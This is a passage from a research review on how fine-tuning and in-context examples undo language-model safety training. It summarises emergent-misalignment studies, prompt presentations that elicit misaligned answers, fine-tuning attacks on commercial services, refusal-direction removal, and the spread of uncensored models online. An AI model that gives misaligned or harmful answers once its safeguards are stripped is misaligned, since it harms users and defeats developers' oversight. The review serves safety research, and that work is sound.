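Misalignment from fine-tuning can also stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for answers in a code format. The effect also persisted in models they trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples. Wang and colleagues had reported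 that 200 benign examples fully suppressed misalignment, but tests without cues from the training data could easily have missed any remaining misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers after training on the educational control examples, when the test prompts included cues from those examples. This control had at first seemed not to cause misalignment.

### The same harmful answers, presented differently

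In late 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt could cause emergent misalignment without changing the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein give the rates as 2% to 17% for examples of bad medical and security advice, and zero for insecure code, the kind of data Betley and colleagues had used for fine-tuning.

*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports similarly mixed results for a related effect, in which a model that learns a few harmless facts about a historical figure adopts that figure's persona on unrelated topics. Examples in the prompt could cause such broad shifts, but they failed to do so for three datasets from the original fine-tuning research.

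*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied how prompts presented harmful answers while keeping the answers themselves fixed. Each set had eight answers giving either risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. In one version, the answers appeared as demonstrations of an assistant replying to users, followed by a new question for the model to answer. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts from documents. The study used ten sets for each topic and asked 64 test questions after each set.

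Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time with the demonstrations of financial advice and 32.3% with those of sports advice, compared with 0.6% and 0.8% with the documents. The gap was almost as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime, so the model wasn't merely repeating bad advice on the same topic.

The researchers then tried other presentations of one set of financial answers:

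| Presentation | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Document excerpts | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0.0% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue its style | 52.3% |
| Document excerpts, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The instruction had no effect without harmful content. With the instruction in place, the rate fell from 54.3% to 0% when Liu and colleagues replaced the harmful answers with safe ones of about the same length. Harmful content was therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the prompt also had to lead the model to treat it as behaviour to continue. The content didn't have to consist of examples, since a description of a reckless persona without examples produced a rate of 68.8% in the financial version.

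The results with an explicit instruction to copy a reckless style are weaker evidence of emergent misalignment than those with demonstrations alone because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern.

The rate of misaligned answers also varied widely between models. Demonstrations of financial advice gave a rate of 10.9% on Grok 4.1 and 1.6% on Kimi K2.5. With an instruction to continue, Grok's rate was 35.2% when the financial answers appeared as its own earlier replies and 1.0% when they appeared as the output of a software tool. For Gemini, the corresponding rates were 52.4% and 44.8%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a smaller test.

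### Reading a low rate

A low rate of misalignment from in-context examples does not show that a model resists misalignment. Gemini's rate was below 1% when the examples were presented as documents, but about 30% when the same text was presented in another way. This resembles the earlier finding that refusal training can fail when a request changes tense or format.

The zeros for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 each come from only 32 answers per condition, and zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Liu and colleagues also chose the main presentations before knowing which ones would work best on these models, so other presentations might have had more effect.

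A model can score low on misalignment for reasons that have little to do with good values. The main measure doesn't count a model as misaligned if it refuses to answer, fails to pick up the pattern or writes incoherent text. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and never got a misalignment rate above 2.7% with demonstrations, mostly because the models refused or became incoherent.

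In a check of 80 answers, which deliberately included difficult cases, the grading model caught 14 of the 34 answers that a human rater judged misaligned. It raised no false alarms, so the misalignment rates for some of the conditions in that check, including those with an instruction to continue, are probably underestimates.

The surrounding prompt also affects how often attacks succeed. Two kinds of prompt attack that asked Gemini to continue the harmful pattern succeeded 40% to 56% of the time. They never succeeded in 420 attempts when a system message told the model to treat the harmful text as untrusted evidence. That is encouraging for a company that controls the system prompt, but it shows that the low rate depends on the system message as well as the model. Liu and colleagues also didn't test attacks designed to get around the system message.

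### Varying the alignment training first

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether safety training protects a model from becoming misaligned when fine-tuning changes its weights. They compared GPT-4o with a "helpful-only" version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned both on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and on insecure code. The two versions became misaligned to a similar degree, so the safety training gave no visible protection.

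Reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards some of a model's own answers, gave a different result. Wang and colleagues rewarded both o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a helpful-only version of it for giving bad answers. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned. The researchers suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it imitates answers that someone else supplies. A model that rarely gives malicious answers would produce fewer of them for the grader to reward.

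So safety training can sometimes limit the damage from a harmful change to the weights. This is one of the clearer exceptions to the claim that safety training gives little protection. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the helpful-only version still refused some requests.

Alignment training can also start during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one misaligned. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any safety training.

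| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents about AI behaving well | 9% |

The advantage of training on the well-behaved examples persisted after ordinary safety training. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rate was 9% for the model trained on them and 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The advantage also persisted after fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of harmless coding and multiple-choice data.

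But it didn't help against narrow harmful data. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and every model became broadly misaligned after each kind. No version of the pretraining text was consistently better than the others. A model can therefore start out much better aligned, and stay that way through a lot of harmless training, without being harder to misalign deliberately. The models were small, and they trained only one of each kind, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

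Models that start out better aligned may even lose more alignment when fine-tuned. Among the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on insecure code, those with higher initial alignment scores lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60). This fits the earlier experiment by Ji and colleagues, in which models trained on more safe examples lost safety faster. However, a model with a high score has more room to drop, which would produce some correlation on its own. Schreiber and Goldstein also caution that the higher-scoring models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. The p-value of 0.002 matches a correlation of this size across about 24 data points, so the calculation probably counts each model's two training runs separately, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

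It may be easier to predict which questions will draw misaligned answers than which models will become misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations that each test question produced in Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters before fine-tuning. From these, they predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in alignment scores after fine-tuning. This could help developers choose test questions, but it doesn't show whether one kind of safety training leaves a model more resistant to misalignment than another.

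### Both routes on the same or similar models

Some of the models that resisted examples in a prompt became misaligned after fine-tuning. The table shows both sets of results. "Financial" and "sports" refer to the same public collections of bad advice in both columns.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% with 8 financial examples (Liu and colleagues) | Financial advice caused misalignment, which grew as the model fitted the data better (Zhang and colleagues) |
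| Qwen3-32B | 0% with 64 financial examples, 9.6% with 128 sports examples (Liu and colleagues) | About 42% after medical advice, 0% after insecure code (Schreiber and Goldstein, citing earlier work) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% with financial examples or false beliefs (Liu and colleagues) | Insecure code lowered alignment in the 397B version (*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*) |
| Small Qwen2.5 models | 2.7% with 8 financial examples, 7B version (Liu and colleagues) | 34.5% after financial advice, 3B version (Haseeb and Tahir) |

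The gap is large and always in the same direction, except that insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B. The same sports advice gave 7.7% when it appeared as documents, so the 9.6% for Qwen3-32B is at most a minor exception. The first row is the closest match because it uses the same model and the same source of harmful advice.

These comparisons are still loose. The studies used different questions, graders and definitions of misalignment, and Liu and colleagues don't give the size of the Qwen3.5 model they tested. The amounts of harmful data also differed greatly. Haseeb and Tahir's financial model was trained on about 5,400 examples, while the 7B model in the same row was given eight. All four rows come from one family of models, and there is no fine-tuning result for Gemini, the model most affected by its prompt, to compare with its 30%.

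### Coverage, strength or mechanism

If the coverage explanation is right and safety training protects only against the kinds of attack it included, more training on prompts should lower the rate of misalignment from familiar prompts but not from fine-tuning. The GPT-4o comparison and the pretraining experiment fit the prediction about fine-tuning. The o3-mini result doesn't, because safety training reduced misalignment from a kind of weight change that the training presumably hadn't included.

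The low in-context rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 would fit the first half if their developers had trained them on similar prompts, but Liu and colleagues had no information about that training. Small open Qwen models also had very low rates, though they have probably had much less red-teaming, so adversarial training isn't needed to explain a low rate.

If fine-tuning differs from prompting only in strength, misalignment should grow with the amount of harmful data or training in both cases, and a strong enough prompt should produce as much misalignment as weak fine-tuning. The strength of fine-tuning clearly matters. In one run by Schreiber and Goldstein, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. For GPT-4o, much smaller training steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the performance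 on the task.

Prompts can also strongly affect some models. Liu and colleagues reached 68% on Gemini, well above the 20% that Betley and colleagues reported for fine-tuned GPT-4o, though the models and questions differ.

In one test on Gemini, however, the misalignment rate fell from about 40% with two to eight financial examples to 7.8% with 64, and refusals became more common as the prompt grew longer. The fall in misalignment doesn't fit this explanation or the S-shaped curve in *Belief Dynamics*, in which behaviour shifts further as examples accumulate. The test used a single set of examples, so the fall could partly reflect which examples the researchers added.

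The remaining explanation is that prompts and fine-tuning cause misalignment through different internal mechanisms. If so, some data should cause misalignment through one method but not the other, as insecure code did. But this could also happen if the two methods differed only in strength, because insecure code is a weak cause of misalignment even in fine-tuning, where it failed on most of the open models.

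Evidence from model activations suggests that prompting and fine-tuning may at least lead to the same internal state. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o's activations they call a "toxic persona". It became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned without changing its weights, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned versions. If direct changes to activations can produce this state, a prompt might produce it too. The success of persona descriptions on Gemini makes that more plausible, though nobody measured the feature in Gemini.

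Different fine-tuning runs also seem to produce misalignment partly through the same attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Haseeb and Tahir ranked the heads in each of their three fine-tuned models by how much they contributed to misalignment, and three heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring the top five heads' original outputs cut the rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads didn't reduce it. The test used only nine questions and didn't include a model misaligned through its prompt for comparison.

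Liu and colleagues looked for a mechanism behind prompt-induced misalignment in gpt-oss-20B, an open model. They found a direction in the model's activations that responded when the prompt combined harmful content with an instruction to continue it. But changing the activations along that direction affected behaviour no more than changing them along unrelated directions, so the direction may be a by-product of the misalignment rather than its cause.

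None of these studies varied how much adversarial training a model had received and then tried to misalign it through examples in the prompt or fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared models with and without safety training as a whole, and Tice and colleagues varied pretraining documents, so neither study isolated the effect of training on prompts found by red-teaming.

A direct test would be to give copies of one model different amounts of adversarial training on some presentations of harmful examples and hold other presentations back. The coverage explanation predicts that the held-out presentations and fine-tuning would still misalign the model. If prompts and fine-tuning cause misalignment through different mechanisms, the training might block even the held-out presentations but leave fine-tuning as effective as before. If fine-tuning works through the same mechanism as prompts and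 is only stronger, each extra round of training should also raise the amount of fine-tuning needed to misalign the model.

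## Evidence from released and customisable models

Laboratory tests can show that fine-tuning undoes safety training, but not whether people outside the laboratory do this or whether companies plan for it. Evidence on both questions comes from commercial fine-tuning services, developers' tests of their own models, and the thousands of modified models that people have posted online.

### Fine-tuning as a service

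*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested how much damage a customer of a fine-tuning service could do to OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ran the same tests on the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each model answered 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 5.

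| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| First harmless dataset | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Second harmless dataset | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The starting figures vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20.

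The two harmless datasets were popular public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Harmless data did less damage than harmful data, but customers are less likely to notice the damage. A company that fine-tunes a model into a tutor for schools has little reason to suspect that its lesson material has weakened the model's refusals.

Qi and colleagues compared a prompt with a weight change more directly. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a role-play instruction of the kind used in jailbreaks, and none of its answers got the top score for harmfulness. They suggest that OpenAI may have prepared the model for such prompts. After they fine-tuned it on ten examples built around the same instruction, 87.3% of its answers got the top score. This fits the claim that protection against prompts doesn't carry over to weight changes. But training on ten examples is a stronger intervention than adding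 an instruction, and the experiment had no copy of the model without the suspected preparation for comparison.

OpenAI already screened customers' fine-tuning data in 2023, but it flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 flagged all of them when Qi and colleagues used it as a grader, so a much better filter was possible. Other data got past every filter they tried, including GPT-4, and still undid the model's refusals. Testing the model after fine-tuning can also miss the damage. One of their models had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on the standard requests but 63.3% under conditions an auditor wouldn't know to test.

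A provider can also mix its own safety examples into each customer's data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 500 to the first harmless dataset cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%. Both reduced rates were still well above the model's original rate.

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about these results before publishing them and said that OpenAI might add protections, so the figures describe the service as it was in 2023. Later research suggests that some gaps remained. In work on emergent misalignment published in 2025 and 2026, outside researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which they could only have done through a fine-tuning service. Insecure code is much harder to recognise as dangerous than openly harmful answers, so these studies don't show that the attacks from 2023 would still work.

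### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that the test developers of open models usually report, how often the released version refuses harmful requests, doesn't measure the main danger, because a determined attacker would modify the model first. Before the release, they fine-tuned the larger model (about 120 billion parameters) to be as dangerous as they could make it. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

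OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse plain harmful requests and to resist jailbreaks and prompt injections. It then attacked the model's weights, first removing the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. This brought the refusal rate close to 0% and preserved the model's general abilities. It is one of the few cases in which a developer hardened a model against adversarial prompts and then attacked its weights. However, OpenAI had no less-hardened copy for comparison, so the test can't establish whether the hardening slowed the attack at all.

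They then tried to increase the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, finding errors in protocols, and long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline on those questions but below experts at finding errors in protocols. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 trained not to refuse. o3 is a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests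 run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models performed about equally on average.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally stronger in biology than the other open models in the comparison (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), but often by a small margin. In the SecureBio tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned the other models for harm, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

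Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The main test used puzzles from hacking competitions. The model's score on the professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level set.

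OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available from open models but wouldn't significantly advance them. This finding contributed to its decision to release the weights. OpenAI based its argument on what the model could do without its refusals, so it in effect treated its own safety training as something an attacker could remove.

The choice of o3 as the closed comparison matters because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and that the model might have performed better with more elaborate software around it. They warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing models, since a series of small improvements could eventually put open models past the threshold.

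The study also includes a small test of data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI hadn't reduced this way. Halving some datasets is a much weaker measure than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two results don't conflict.

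### What other developers measure

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that lets any developer run a simpler version of OpenAI's test. It removes a model's safeguards, either by fine-tuning or by deleting the refusal direction from the weights, and measures the model before and after. The main score is

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests fulfilled

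and the "safety gap" is the rise in this score when the safeguards are gone. For example, a model that answers 80% of the WMDP questions correctly and fulfils 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.04. If it fulfils 95% after the change, it scores 0.76, which gives a gap of 0.72.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The original Llama models typically fulfilled fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while versions with their safeguards removed fulfilled up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy on WMDP-Bio, but accuracy rose with size, from around 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. The difference in danger between the original and modified models therefore grew with size. A developer who tested only the original models would have seen almost no increase in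 danger in larger models.

Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in larger models. Deleting the refusal direction hardly affected quality.

The score is a rough proxy, since a model that only guessed on WMDP would still score about 0.25 if it fulfilled every request. The "before" figure comes from plainly worded requests. Some jailbreaks might have worked on the original models, so the gap doesn't measure how much more an attacker gains from changing the weights than from changing the prompt. The models had only ordinary safety training, but the results from TamperBench suggest that special defences wouldn't have helped much.

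Dombrowski and colleagues found little sign that leading developers of open models tested modified versions of their models. Meta reported that it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba published a brief safety evaluation of Qwen-2.5, which apparently covered only the unmodified model. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1.

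### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reported how its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed on hacking tasks with and without material related to cyberattacks in its training. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house hacking test, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

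The tasks described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) required working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each. Moonshot removed security data from two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks. This cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, presumably because much of the skill comes from being good at programming.

Moonshot made the cuts because it didn't want a freely available model to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. It maintains that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This argument, like OpenAI's for releasing gpt-oss, compares the model with what already exists, so the warning about a series of small steps applies here too. Moonshot reports that an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, higher than the released K3.1 Pro.

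Maier mentions no test of whether fine-tuning would restore the lost ability. Outsiders couldn't run one until Moonshot released the weights, which it planned to do by 4 November. Recovery may well be quick. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. The *Deep Ignorance* models, by contrast, never saw most of the filtered material. An attacker also might not bother to recover the lost 9.5 points, since the model already solves 81% of the tasks.

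### Modified models in public repositories

Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards, uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models and 8,164 held compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. The rest held either blended models or harmful datasets.

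Producers uploaded about 89 original models a month until late 2025. Then someone released a tool that automates the change, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. Instead of fine-tuning, many producers suppress the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024.

Two earlier studies used different search methods. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) counted 8,608 repositories, but its search terms included "roleplay", which may have brought in models not modified to remove safeguards. The three totals therefore don't establish a trend.

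*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also tested a sample of 20 modified models, which fulfilled 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Smaller models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones.

Download counts are a poor measure of harm because one person may download a model many times, and many users have legitimate reasons for wanting fewer refusals. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

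These observations show that many people remove safeguards by changing the weights, but not that adversarial training on prompts fails to protect against such changes, because public repositories don't offer matched models with and without that training. The number of modified versions is also weak evidence of how fragile a model is. 10a Labs attributes the growing share of modified versions based on Chinese models to those models' availability, and people presumably upload successful modifications more often than failed ones.

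### When only the provider holds the weights

If a company keeps its weights private and doesn't sell fine-tuning, training against adversarial prompts addresses the kind of attack its users can carry out. They can't exploit a weakness that appears only after fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the provider can also filter inputs and outputs, block users or retire the model.

The results with harmless data suggest that a provider's own routine update could undo some of its earlier safety work. The provider has a large advantage over a customer because it can repeat its safety tests and training before each release. The remaining danger is damage that the tests miss, such as misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

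Theft removes the provider's advantage, because the filters and account controls stay on the company's servers. A thief might also gain more than from an open model, since Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards exposed more dangerous capability in larger models. Hardening a private model against prompts therefore does little to limit the damage from theft, so the company must rely mainly on keeping the weights secure.
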